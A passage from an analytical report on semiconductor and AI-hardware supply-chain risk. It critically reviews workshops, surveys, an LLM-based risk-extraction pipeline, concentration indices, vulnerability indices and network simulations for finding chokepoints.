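Workshops are one way to find such gaps, because people from different parts of an industry correct each other's lists. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-day workshop in Europe in early 2025 with 18 experts, nine from industry, five from universities and four from policy. Most were based in Germany or elsewhere in Europe, and only six attended both days. The chipmaker Infineon and the electronics company Sony helped organise the workshop.

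On the first day the participants worked in three small groups, each covering two or three stages of the supply chain. Each person wrote down an action at one of these stages, such as sourcing a material, along with the problem it raised and the people it involved. Each group then discussed the notes and agreed on sets that each linked an action, a challenge and a stakeholder. Next it placed the risks on a three-by-three matrix, rating likelihood as rare, possible or frequent and severity as negligible, moderate or extreme. Finally it proposed remedies and named someone responsible for each. The second day covered visions of the industry's future.

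Four researchers sorted the notes into nine kinds of challenge, including environmental damage, human rights, governance and industrial espionage, and the remedies into eleven categories. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues organise their results by theme, so their conclusions rely little on the ratings. They emphasise conflicts between goals. For example, if every region builds its own plants for sovereignty, the industry uses more water and energy and emits more persistent chemicals.

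Much of this was already familiar to people who follow the industry, and the workshop's call for second and third suppliers is standard advice. The notes on skills are more useful. Participants wrote that universities rarely teach chip testing, which people see as old-fashioned, and that education in advanced packaging is lacking. Market-share data would not show these gaps, but they affect how fast a new packaging plant could replace TSMC's, because a government could buy the machines and still lack people to run them. Most participants were European, so the finding describes Europe better than it does Taiwan or South Korea.

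### The European alliance's matrix

The European Commission has also set up a permanent forum for consulting the industry, the Industrial Alliance on Processors and Semiconductor Technologies. The alliance had more than 100 members by March 2025, according to *EU Chip Chronicles* (2025), a magazine from ALLPROS.eu, the project that supports the alliance. The alliance's supply chain working group maintains a chance-and-risk matrix, in which members plot each risk or opportunity by its estimated impact in millions of euros and the resources needed to address it. Items that score high on both are considered the most critical and call for joint European action.

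A company setting its own priorities would probably start instead with problems where spending a little prevents a large loss. The alliance's rule makes sense if members can deal with those problems alone. But it draws officials' attention to the problems that cost the most to fix, and the matrix has no separate axis for how likely each problem is.

Filling such a matrix by hand takes analysts weeks. Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, built a pipeline that extracts the items from company documents. They chose five alliance members: Intel, Infineon, Texas Instruments, the gas supplier Air Liquide and the wafer maker Siltronic. For each company, they ran 44 web searches for annual reports, regulatory filings and similar documents from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o then processed the text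 in blocks of 200 lines, discarded blocks that mentioned no risk or opportunity, and sorted the rest into 180 categories. This produced about 167,000 items, which fell to 76,207 after the researchers merged those with nearly identical wording.

A formula then scored each item by multiplying three numbers. The first was a weight for the category, from 0.8 for topics such as reputation to 1.4 for geopolitics. The second reduced the score of older documents by roughly 10 percent a year. The third raised the score if the item was linked to major past events, such as the American export restrictions on China's chip industry. GPT-4o adjusted the scores of the top 100 risks and top 100 opportunities for each company according to their relevance to semiconductors and to Europe.

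To check the extraction, Salkić and colleagues had another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge 500 of the items. They report that 92.6 percent were valid, but the figure falls to 76.0 percent without the items the model rated only partly valid. All 37 invalid items came from documents about another company. A fully valid item is something a company's documents describe as a risk or an opportunity, but it may be neither likely nor important.

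The ranking is harder to assess. For each company, one expert picked and ordered ten risks and ten opportunities from the pipeline's top 100. Salkić and colleagues compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists agree exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.55 for risks and 0.72 for opportunities, up from 0.44 and 0.36 before GPT-4o's adjustment. These averages conceal a wide spread:

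| Company | Risks | Opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Intel | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Air Liquide | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Texas Instruments | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Siltronic | 0.24 | 0.94 |

With only ten items in a list, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 before chance is an unlikely explanation, and among the correlations for risks, only Infineon's does. The experts also saw the pipeline's scores while they worked, which would have drawn their rankings towards those scores. Infineon's result needs particular caution because four of the six researchers work there, and one of them, Hans Ehm, co-chairs the alliance's working group on supply chains. The formula's weights also come partly from consultations with industry experts, and if those experts were from Infineon, the formula would suit the company.

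Salkić and colleagues conclude that trade restrictions are the dominant risk across the five companies. This may be true, but the method is biased towards that conclusion. A geopolitical item starts with a score 75 percent higher than a reputational one of the same date, and the historical events that most influence the scores are all recent trade and industrial policies. Experts could then choose only from the formula's 100 highest-scoring items. The final step also departs from the alliance's matrix, since GPT-4o rated the chosen items from 1 to 10 on impact and urgency, and nobody estimated euros or resources.

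The choice of documents matters more than the scoring for finding chokepoints. Companies write annual reports for investors and regulators, and seldom name the suppliers they could not replace. This limits the pipeline, as it does the networks that researchers reconstruct from company websites. Salkić and colleagues did not test how many risks in the documents the pipeline missed. They acknowledge that it covers Air Liquide poorly, because it processes only English text and many of that company's documents are in French.

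### Voluntary and compulsory surveys

Governments can ask companies directly for information missing from their reports. In September 2021, during the global chip shortage, the US Commerce Department published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*. More than 150 organisations replied, including nearly every major chipmaker. The department's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* identifies wafer production as the main bottleneck, alongside shortages of materials and of assembly, test and packaging. The worst shortages were in older kinds of chip for cars, medical devices and broadband equipment.

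The best-known result was that buyers' median stock of chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five, so a two-week closure abroad could stop an American factory. No public dataset contained anything comparable. However, the figure covers only the products that buyers had found hardest to obtain, and Knight, in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*, notes that it came from 25 companies.

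The department described the request as voluntary, but officials followed up with companies that had not replied or had given little detail. "We believe we will get the information we need", they wrote. They had some reason for confidence, because the Defense Production Act allows the US government to require companies to answer surveys about the industrial base. The request therefore shows what a voluntary survey can achieve when companies know a compulsory one could follow.

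Later surveys of chip users have not carried such a threat. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) surveyed 503 companies in Germany, 457 of which use semiconductors, about procurement risks. This sample is a much better guide to buyers' concerns than 25 volunteers, but it can reveal little about the upper tiers of the supply chain because, as the Commerce Department found, buyers do not always know where their chips come from.

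Teer (2026), in *The EU Semiconductor Geopolitical Risk Survey*, reports the views of 55 people from industry, government and think tanks, out of 237 invited. Each scored 20 risks from 0 to 10, once for the threat to chip supply and once for the threat to European competitiveness. A conflict in the Taiwan Strait scored highest for supply, at 8.20. Policymakers, however, saw export controls on materials as the biggest threat to supply and scored them 9.00, while industry respondents gave them 7.33. Companies may know of stocks and substitutes that officials don't, or they may underestimate how far a government would go. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because respondents gave one number for probability and impact together, and the instructions did not explicitly tell them to consider both.

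The list of 20 risks omitted intellectual property theft. The organisers had cut it down from more than 80 and asked eight people from industry and research organisations whether it was complete. Espionage also came up only briefly at the German-centred workshop. Group consultation seems to be a poor way to study confidentiality, perhaps because few managers want to discuss a theft in front of competitors.

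Non-response does more damage to a survey of suppliers than to a survey of opinion, because the resulting map will miss a chokepoint if the only maker of some chemical does not answer. This is the best argument for legally requiring companies to answer. But a government can compel only companies within its legal reach, and an EU law would not oblige a small Japanese supplier with no European business to answer. A company that is compelled to answer can also report only what it knows, which may not extend beyond its own suppliers.

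Industry groups in Europe oppose mandatory reporting for other reasons. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) argues for voluntary data sharing, with mandatory reporting as a last resort, because officials would receive figures that are hard to interpret out of context. This concern has some merit, since even specialist databases disagree about which processes Samsung runs. Orgalim, which represents technology manufacturers, also opposes mandatory reporting, and in the same list of proposals asks for a stronger industry role on the European Semiconductor Board, which advises the Commission. If both proposals were adopted, companies would have more say in policy and officials would have no independent way to check what they said. The Commission's June 2026 proposal for a second Chips Act nevertheless includes information duties.

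### Subsidies, secrets and absent groups

Companies that answer a government's questions about shortages may also hope to receive government funding. In January 2022 the Commerce Department published its survey results with a press release, *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*, that called on Congress to approve $52 billion for domestic chip production. The trade magazine IndustryWeek observed that the conclusion echoed manufacturers such as Intel, which stood to receive some of the money. The department used figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' lobby, to show that existing plants were running at over 90 percent of capacity. The association, which says it represents 98 percent of the American industry by revenue (SIA, 2021), had already made its own submission to the government's supply chain review.

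The shortage was real, and both buyers and sellers reported it. But a global lack of chip plants did not mean that new ones had to be in the United States, since a plant in Japan or Germany would also have relieved the shortage. An analyst can accept a company's account of its capacity and still treat its preferred remedy as a request. Separating the two is harder when companies write the policy advice themselves, as 16 chip and technology companies did for Europe in the Industry Advisory Group's *Industry Policy Blueprint for Semiconductor Sovereignty, Competitiveness and Resilience* (2026).

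Cross-checking offers some protection. The 2021 request went to both producers and buyers, so officials could compare the demand a chipmaker reported with the orders its customers reported. This catches exaggeration by one side but fails when both sides gain from the same exaggeration, as might happen if a subsidy promised to increase chipmakers' supply and lower prices for carmakers.

Trade secrets require different remedies. The Defense Production Act generally bars the US government from publishing answers it has classed as confidential. The Commerce Department offered a similar safeguard in its 2021 request, posting public versions of companies' answers without the details the companies had marked as confidential. Some companies still hesitate to put sensitive data in writing. Teer recommends Delphi workshops, in which participants fill in a survey, discuss the results in confidence and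 then repeat the survey.

SC4EU, a European research project, has tried to collect demand figures that companies keep confidential. It aims to stop companies from over-ordering in a shortage, which makes demand look larger at each tier of the supply chain. Its survey uses multi-party computation, which calculates a total without revealing the numbers behind it. In a simple version, a company that expects to need 500 wafers splits the figure into three random-looking numbers, such as 210, −90 and 380, and sends each to a different computer. Other companies do the same. Each computer adds up the numbers it receives, and the three subtotals add up to the industry's total demand. The project had completed its first full run by November 2025, according to the Commission's project record on CORDIS, *True demand-driven semiconductor supply chains for Europe*.

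Publishing only industry totals hides each company's figures when there are many companies, but not at a chokepoint, where there are few. If two firms make a material, each can subtract its own output from the total to learn the other's. If only one firm makes it, the total is that firm's output. Aggregating the data also cannot hide the identity of a sole supplier. For the inputs that matter most, a government therefore has to promise confidentiality to individual companies and keep their answers off the published map.

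Questionnaires don't reach everyone involved. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that their workshop included no workers from the upstream stages and no residents living near plants or mines. An analyst using the power and interest grid would class most of these people as having little power and promise to keep them informed. But they can still affect supply by striking or objecting to a building permit, and they may know about a leak or a water shortage before head office does. An obvious remedy is to invite a representative, but ACCA's *All about stakeholders*, a guide for accountancy students, warns that it is often unclear how reliably anyone speaks for a group with no voice of its own.

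Workers cannot always supply the missing information either. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues cite a 2020 study of semiconductor workplaces, which found that a third of the chemical products used there contained at least one ingredient that the manufacturer kept secret. Workers handling those products therefore could not tell an analyst who made every ingredient.

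## Measuring concentration and the difficulty of substitution

Tables and interviews can give an analyst the suppliers and market shares for dozens of inputs, but a government has time to study only a few closely. Analysts usually shorten the list by combining each input's market shares into one score, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which American competition authorities use to judge mergers. The HHI is quick to calculate from figures already in the map. It measures how concentrated supply is, so judging how hard suppliers are to replace requires other evidence.

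### Squaring the shares

If supplier i has a share sᵢ of the market, written as a fraction, the index is

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

Squaring market shares gives large suppliers extra weight. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which score 2,600, while four equal firms would score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce it, so the market in the example is as concentrated as one with about 3.8 equal suppliers.

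Advanced packaging is the simplest case in AI hardware. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share at 90 percent, which gives a concentration score of 8,100 (0.9 squared times 10,000), equivalent to about 1.2 equal-sized suppliers. This leaves out the other 10 percent, but if one firm did all of it, the score would rise only to 8,200. An error in TSMC's share, which is a market research firm's estimate, would matter more. The score would be 7,225 at 85 percent and 9,025 at 95 percent.

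Akimitsu gives high-bandwidth memory a concentration score of 4,174. The shares behind that score appear in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), which lists SK hynix with 57 percent of revenue in the last quarter of 2025, Samsung with 22 and Micron with 21. The squares of these shares are 3,249, 484 and 441, which add up to 4,174, equivalent to a market with 2.4 equal suppliers. Akimitsu's table is dated July 2026, so the shares were already about two quarters old.

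The score changes if the analyst groups the same sales by country instead of by company. SK hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so South Korea has 79 percent by headquarters and the United States has 21 percent. The score is then 6,682, equivalent to 1.5 equal-sized suppliers.

The two scores can move in opposite directions. By the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50 percent, Samsung 33 and Micron 18 (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). The score by firm fell to about 3,900, while the score by country rose to about 7,100. Buyers were less exposed to an accident at SK hynix than six months earlier, but more exposed to a South Korean export ban.

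### From AI models to gallium

Akimitsu's main contribution is to put very different markets on this one scale. The last column below converts each score into equal suppliers.

| Step or material | What the score counts | HHI | Equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | Firms | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Firms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | Firms | 2,030 | 4.9 |
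| High-bandwidth memory | Firms | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | Firms | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | Firms | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Cobalt refining | Countries | 6,241 | 1.6 |
| Tungsten production | Countries | 6,242 | 1.6 |
| Rare-earth processing | Countries | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Graphite processing | Countries | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | Countries | 9,804 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises from AI models back towards raw materials, while regulators pay most attention to the models. The claim about concentration is only partly right. Lithography, in the middle of the chain, has the highest score, and the table switches from counting firms to counting countries where the minerals begin. Counting countries also raises the score for models: Akimitsu's figures for the developers of leading models are about 490 by firm in 2025 and about 5,500 by country in 2026.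 The country score is nearly as high as the score for memory. The minerals might look less concentrated by firm if several Chinese companies share the output.

The scores also differ in quality, so Akimitsu gives every figure one of four confidence labels. Official statistics, such as the US Geological Survey's country shares for gallium, are "measured". A score calculated from them is "derived". An industry body's estimate with stated assumptions, such as the shares in cobalt refining, is "modeled". A figure used in place of another quantity is a "proxy", such as cloud computing revenue used to represent the computing capacity that companies have installed. The labels help readers tell estimates from counts, but they don't indicate how large the error might be.

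Many sources group small suppliers together as "others". Akimitsu counts their output in the market total but leaves them out of the sum of squared shares, as if the group consisted of countless tiny firms, so the score is a lower bound. A lower bound is cautious for packaging, where the argument is that the market is highly concentrated, but it favours the argument that concentration is low in AI models. For cobalt, rare earths and graphite, the published score is China's share squared, so it contains no more information than the share itself.

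American authorities call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is above 1,800, and Akimitsu uses that threshold as a common reference. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the threshold is meant to identify mergers that may substantially lessen competition. It doesn't measure whether production would survive the loss of a supplier. Five equal suppliers score 2,000, which is above the threshold, but if each had a quarter of its capacity idle, any four could replace the output of the fifth.

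### Why a cheap input can stop production

A competition authority worries that a dominant supplier will raise its price. The harm to a chipmaker would depend on the share of the chip's cost that goes to the supplier's input.

Suppose a chip costs C to make and requires x units of an input with price p. The input's share of the cost, θ, is px/C. If the price rises by a small amount Δp, the chipmaker pays xΔp more per chip, so its cost rises by the fraction xΔp/C = (px/C) × (Δp/p), which is θ times the percentage rise in price. Economists write this as ∂ln C/∂ln p = θ. For a large price rise, the cost rises by at most θ times the percentage rise in price, because the chipmaker can respond by using less of the input.

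Akimitsu describes gallium as a negligible part of a chip's cost but gives no figure. If gallium made up 0.1 percent of the cost, a price ten times as high would make the chip at most 0.9 percent more expensive. A low cost share also gives chipmakers some protection in a partial shortage, because they can outbid other users of gallium without raising their own costs much.

If each chip needs x units of gallium and there is no substitute, the number of chips cannot exceed the available gallium divided by x. Once deliveries stop and stocks run out, output is zero at any price. An export ban has this effect because buyers cannot secure supplies by offering more. China, which produces about 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, required licences for its export in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. The price outside China rose sharply.

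Memory is an exception to Akimitsu's general rule that losing an input matters more than paying more for it, because memory buyers have to worry about both. Global revenue from DRAM, the type of chip used to build high-bandwidth memory, rose 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, mostly because of higher prices, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). If memory made up a third of a server's cost, doubling the price of memory would raise the server's cost by a third.

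### Combining several inputs in one index

An AI company needs chips, electricity, money and staff at the same time, so somebody assessing the whole industry has to decide how to combine the scores. Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, which they revised in March 2026, tried this for the makers of large general-purpose AI models. They started from the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the failed seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It describes production in which one bad component can ruin the whole product. Their index is

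1 − Π(1 − Vᵢ)^αᵢ

where Vᵢ is the vulnerability of input i, from 0 to 1, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The term 1 − Vᵢ is the input's strength, and the formula multiplies the strengths together.

If two equally weighted inputs have vulnerabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their strengths are 0.1 and 0.9. The square roots of these strengths are about 0.32 and 0.95, and their product is 0.30, so the index is 0.70. A plain average of the vulnerabilities would be 0.50. If the first input, such as chips, were certain to fail and the second, such as electricity, were perfectly safe, the average would still be 0.50, but the index would be 1.00, reflecting that electricity cannot make up for a lack of chips.

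Pirrone and colleagues used five inputs, each scored from two to four indicators:

| Input | Weight | Vulnerability | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0.40 | 0.854 | Taiwan's share of leading-edge capacity; concentration of foundries and of accelerator designers |
| Energy | 0.30 | 0.900 | Growth of AI's energy use and emissions against world growth; slowing gains in efficiency |
| Capital | 0.15 | 0.525 | Dependence on cloud companies and venture capital; spending and valuations against revenue |
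| Talent | 0.10 | 0.537 | Concentration of researchers, publications and patents |
| Data | 0.05 | 0.293 | Models' benchmark scores; training cost against revenue |

They report an overall vulnerability of 0.82, which they call extreme. But the figures in the table multiply out to 0.81, and their weighted arithmetic average is 0.76. The elaborate formula changes the result little here because the two inputs with the largest weights are also the two most vulnerable.

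The weights make more difference. A language model proposed them under the researchers' supervision, by considering how far production would fall if the supply of each input halved. With equal weights, Pirrone and colleagues report 0.55, although their published figures give 0.59. They also ran 10,000 trials in which they varied every indicator at random by up to 20 percent. In these trials, 95 percent of the results fell between 0.76 and 0.87 with the chosen weights, and between 0.47 and 0.63 with equal weights. The two ranges do not overlap, so the choice of weights matters more than errors of that size in the data.

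The formula is also less strict about missing inputs than the theory behind it, because one input can make up for another until a strength reaches zero. For example, halving the strength of computing would leave the index unchanged if the strength of energy rose from 0.10 to 0.25. Some substitution does happen, since China uses abundant electricity to run larger clusters of less efficient chips. But allowing it fits poorly with the paper's claim that these inputs cannot compensate for one another.

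The energy score is the weakest part of the index. Pirrone and colleagues assign the maximum vulnerability whenever AI's energy use grows faster than world energy production, and they estimate 15 percent growth for AI's use and 4 percent for world production. Fast growth from a small base need not cause a shortage. If AI used 1 percent of the world's energy, 15 percent growth would add demand equal to 0.15 percent of the supply, while the supply grew by 4 percent. They score emissions the same way. Only the third indicator, on efficiency, keeps the energy score below 1, and they have low confidence in it. When they drop the two indicators they trust least, energy vulnerability and the whole index both become 1, regardless of the chip score. They think this strengthens their finding, but it seems to show that a rule for capping one indicator determines the result. An index of 1 implies that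 production cannot be sustained at all, yet the six developers they studied were releasing new models at the time.

The data score has a similar flaw. It uses models' benchmark results to estimate how scarce training data is, so better models would make data look more plentiful.

For hardware, the index omits packaging, memory and lithography, which account for several of the chokepoints in AI chip production. Adding them would be difficult. ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, so scoring that input on concentration would give it a vulnerability of 1 and push the index to 1 as well. An index built this way cannot rank single-supplier inputs against each other, and those are the inputs analysts most need to rank.

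### What market shares leave out

A concentration score can miss much of the difficulty of replacing a supplier, as Samsung's recent effort to regain its share of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market shows. That share fell from 40 percent to 22 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to Wccftech's *The Tables Are Turning for Samsung in the HBM Market*, even though Samsung had some of the largest DRAM capacity in the industry. Reports that AMD had adopted Samsung's HBM came in the second quarter of 2025, and similar reports about Nvidia came in the third. Samsung's share then stayed at 21 to 23 percent until early 2026 and rose to 33 percent in the second quarter.

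Samsung already made the product and had large factories, yet it needed about three quarters after the reports of Nvidia's approval to increase its share substantially. A newcomer would need longer. Samsung's rival SK hynix told investors that its advantages "cannot be replicated in a short period of time", as quoted in The Tribune's *Samsung narrows SK hynix HBM lead as HBM4 shipments accelerate*. SK hynix has an interest in saying so, but Samsung's slow recovery supports the claim. The HHI for 2025 treats Samsung as an alternative for every customer, including those that had not yet approved its parts.

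An approved supplier also needs spare capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM unit shipments rose by only about 4 percent from the previous quarter, despite very high prices. Counterpoint expects the main new memory plants to start production only in 2028. Three sold-out suppliers protect a buyer much less than three with idle lines, but the score is the same in both cases.

Market shares also stay the same when customers run down their stocks, as American chip buyers did before the 2021 survey. A buyer with six months of an input in stock, unlike one with five days' worth, can wait for a second supplier to pass its tests.

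The Herfindahl-Hirschman index depends on which products the analyst treats as technically equivalent and so counts in the same market. Counterpoint's figures for the second quarter of 2026 give an index of about 2,750 for all DRAM and about 3,900 for high-bandwidth memory alone. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company, had 10 percent of the wider market but does not appear among the makers of high-bandwidth memory. If CXMT could start making it within weeks, the wider market would be the right one for judging supply, but Samsung's experience suggests that no company can. *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports third-quarter shares of 38, 29, 21 and 9 percent for the four largest DRAM makers, which give a similar index of about 2,800.

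Akimitsu argues that a high score for one of these narrow steps reflects a real obstacle, because each market's boundary lies where users have few or no ready substitutes. This is a sensible way to draw boundaries, but it requires judging how hard substitution is before calculating the score, so the score is not independent evidence of that difficulty.

### Adding replacement time

An assessor can bring these facts together by estimating how much production a particular loss would cost. Let s be the share of supply that disappears, r the share that other suppliers, substitutes and more sparing use can cover in the meantime, T the number of weeks until supply recovers, and K the stock, in weeks of normal use. Then

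lost production = (s − r) × T − K

in weeks of full output, or zero if the result is negative. It is a rough method. It assumes that recovery comes all at once and that companies share out their stocks sensibly, but it requires the analyst to write down every number that the HHI leaves out.

Suppose a purified chemical has one maker, whose plant burns down. A replacement takes 30 weeks and customers hold 20 weeks of stock, so the loss is 1.00 × 30 − 20, or 10 weeks of output. Suppose instead that SK hynix, which supplies half of the high-bandwidth memory market, stops production. The other two makers can cover 10 percentage points, recovery takes 60 weeks (roughly the wait until new plants open in 2028), and customers hold four weeks of stock, so the loss is 0.40 × 60 − 4, or 20 weeks. That is twice the loss for the chemical, even though memory has an HHI of about 3,900 and the chemical 10,000.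 If the South Korean government stopped both Korean companies from exporting and Micron could add only three points, the loss would be 0.80 × 60 − 4, or 44 weeks.

All of these inputs except the market shares are invented, and the ranking depends on them. If the chemical took a year to replace, its loss would be 32 weeks and it would rank above the accident at SK hynix. Replacement time is usually the number analysts know least about, so they should give a range for it and check whether the ranking is the same at both ends.

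Minerals provide a real example of how rankings change. For each one, Akimitsu listed possible substitutes and ways to build new supply:

| Mineral | HHI | Substitutes | Route to new supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 9,804 | None of importance | Add recovery equipment to existing alumina and zinc plants |
| Rare earths | 8,100 | Ferrite magnets, with about a tenth of the strength | Mine allied reserves, then build processing plants |
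| Tungsten | 6,242 | Materials that reduce the amount needed | Mine some allied reserves, then refine |
| Cobalt | 6,241 | Cobalt-free batteries, now over half of the electric-car market | Refine outside China; half of the ore is in the Congo |

Gallium has the highest HHI. Akimitsu instead puts rare-earth processing and tungsten among the hardest problems, because their substitutes work poorly and new supply requires mines as well as refineries. New gallium supply doesn't require mines, because gallium occurs as a trace element in aluminium ore. A 2016 assessment estimated that existing plants could recover five times the output at the time if they installed the equipment. Several countries outside China have announced such projects since 2023. Cobalt and tungsten have nearly identical HHI scores, but battery makers are already making batteries without cobalt.

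The new ranking applies only over a period of years. In the first months of a complete cut-off, gallium would still be among the worst cases, because it has no good substitute and little is produced elsewhere. An assessment should therefore state its time horizon, and a government may need separate lists for choosing what to stockpile and what to build.

Substitution is also usually partial. According to a US Department of Energy estimate that Akimitsu cites, makers of certain magnets would use about 43 percent less heavy rare earth if its price doubled. In the formula above, such savings increase r even if no manufacturer switches to another material. But copper has cost more than three and a half times as much as aluminium for most of the past five years, and the expected wholesale switch to aluminium has not happened.

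For large networks of suppliers, researchers can test by simulation whether substitutability changes the ranking. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (Rolf, Inoue and Lang, 2026) does this for the global car industry, using a commercial database of about 77,000 firms. When a supplier fails in the model, its customers try once a week to find a replacement, and candidates can accept work only up to their capacity. Under the looser of two rules, any firm that shares a product with the failed supplier is a candidate, which gives the typical lost input about 31,000 possible replacements. The stricter rule admits only firms whose products have names similar in meaning to that of the lost product.

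The strict rule made losses after a major supplier failed four to five times larger, and it changed which suppliers mattered most. Using only firms' positions in the network identified 20 of the 50 most damaging suppliers, while an index that also included the substitutability of their products identified 32. Part of that improvement was circular, because the simulation used to rank suppliers by damage also included substitutability. Only 6 percent of the links recorded which product the supplier delivered, so Rolf and colleagues estimated the rest. Under other estimates and similarity thresholds, the strict rule multiplied losses by between 1.2 and 18. Parts with similar names are not always interchangeable either. For example, a customer may have approved only one of two memory stacks with the same generation name.

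## Tracing how a disruption spreads

A buyer with two suppliers can lose both at once if they depend on the same firm. For example, if only two factories, A and B, make a chip and each has half of the market, the HHI for this step is 5,000 and a buyer can order from either factory. But if both factories buy their photoresist from one firm, R, and R's plant burns down, A and B stop together.

How much output the world loses depends on substitutes and stocks. If R needs 26 weeks to rebuild, the earlier formula for lost production gives these results:

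| Case | Weeks of full output lost |
|---|---|
| No substitute and no stock | 26.0 |
| Another maker covers 30 percent of the need | 18.2 |
| Factories hold three months (13 weeks) of stock | 13.0 |
| Both the substitute and the stock | 5.2 |

The stock saves more than the substitute here only because the stoppage is short. If R took a year to rebuild, the substitute would save 15.6 weeks, while the stock would still save only 13.

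Scoring photoresist separately would expose R, but only if someone had listed photoresist. Even a full set of scores leaves out how the firms are connected. Suppose the chip needs a resist, supplied equally by P and Q, and a gas, supplied equally by M and N. Every step scores 5,000. An earthquake then destroys P and N, which are in the same valley. If factory A buys from P and N, and factory B buys from Q and M, only A stops. If A buys from P and M, and B buys from Q and N, each factory lacks one input and both stop. The scores are the same in both cases, so an analyst also needs to know who buys from whom.

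### Money flows and trade networks

Economists have long traced indirect dependence with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry cᵢⱼ is the value of input i that industry j buys per dollar of its output. If C is the grid of all these entries, f is what final customers buy and x is each industry's total output, then x = Cx + f. Solving for x gives

x = (I − C)⁻¹f = f + Cf + C²f + …

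where I is the identity matrix. Each further term adds the purchases one tier up. Suppose a carmaker spends 1 cent of each dollar of output on chips and 20 cents on electronics, and electronics firms spend 10 cents of each dollar on chips. The car then depends on 3 cents' worth of chips, two of which are inside the electronics.

Official input-output tables usually combine chips with computers and phones. In *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD working paper, Haramboure, Lalanne and colleagues (2023) built tables that treat chips as a separate industry. They used national tables from five economies that account for 75 percent of the industry's value added, and assumed that every other economy had the purchasing pattern of a similar one. In 2018, chips made up about 8 percent of the value of finished electronics, compared with 2 percent for coal, oil and gas. The tables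 can also show that a country that imports few Taiwanese chips directly still depends on them through the electronics it imports.

However, industry totals cannot reveal a firm like R. Its photoresist is a tiny part of the chemicals industry, and the two factories it supplies are counted in the same chip industry. National accounts also record machines as investment, so a stoppage at ASML would not show up in the tables. Haramboure and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the tables leave out substitutes and stocks.

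Network analysis represents firms or countries as nodes joined by links, and centrality measures rank the nodes by their position. Degree counts a node's links. Betweenness, which Köse and colleagues used to follow Nvidia and TSMC, counts the shortest paths that run through a node. PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages, gives more weight to links from important nodes. These measures can mislead. In the example, suppose ten server makers each buy from both A and B. Each factory then has 11 links, while R has two. R's betweenness is zero because no path runs through the start of a chain. Degree and betweenness therefore rank R below the factories, although losing R would stop both factories.

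In a simulated attack, analysts delete nodes and see whether the network falls apart. This test can fail in the same way. Deleting R stops all chip production, but the network looks almost undamaged because A, B and the server makers are still connected to one another. Deleting A and B breaks it into isolated pieces. A more useful test would check, after each deletion, whether every remaining firm can still get each input it needs.

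The National Security Data and Policy Institute (NSDPI) at the University of Virginia used both techniques in a series of papers on microelectronics trade. The April instalment of its *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025) matched 18 materials to customs codes, collected 79,780 yearly export records from a United Nations database, and built a network for each product and year, with countries as nodes. Customs codes are broad. Photoresist chemicals, for example, share one with other photographic chemicals. The trade figures also often made supply look less concentrated than mine locations did, because materials pass through several exporting countries.

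The simulated attack followed in May. NSDPI found that trade in many key materials depends on a few central countries, and that removing the top 10 percent of trading countries fragmented the whole network. The database covers more than 200 countries, so a tenth could be as many as 20 of the best-connected exporters, more than any ordinary embargo or earthquake would remove. Fragmentation also measures broken trade links rather than lost production, and a country with its own mines or stocks might keep producing.

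In June, NSDPI ranked countries by the shock that removing each would cause. It concluded that the United States is disproportionately exposed to suppliers of processed inputs, especially in China, Britain, Germany and the rest of the EU. A method published in July identified the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Turkey, the United States and Japan as countries that combine a large effect on trade with unusual export patterns. NSDPI acknowledged that these first results gave China too little weight. China produces nearly all of the world's gallium, so a method that underrates it is not ready to guide policy. China may have been underrated because it exports so many things that its pattern seems unexceptional.

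### Simulating individual firms

Agent-based simulations go further by giving each firm rules for what to do when a supplier fails. In the car-industry model that Rolf and colleagues published in November 2026, a firm that has lost a supplier contacts three possible replacements a week. These suppliers serve their existing customers first, and their spare capacity averages a quarter of their current sales. If the firm runs out of candidates or time to search, it fails. Failed firms drop out of the network at random, but tend to do so sooner if they are small or have lost a large share of their supply. Their customers then start searching for replacements.

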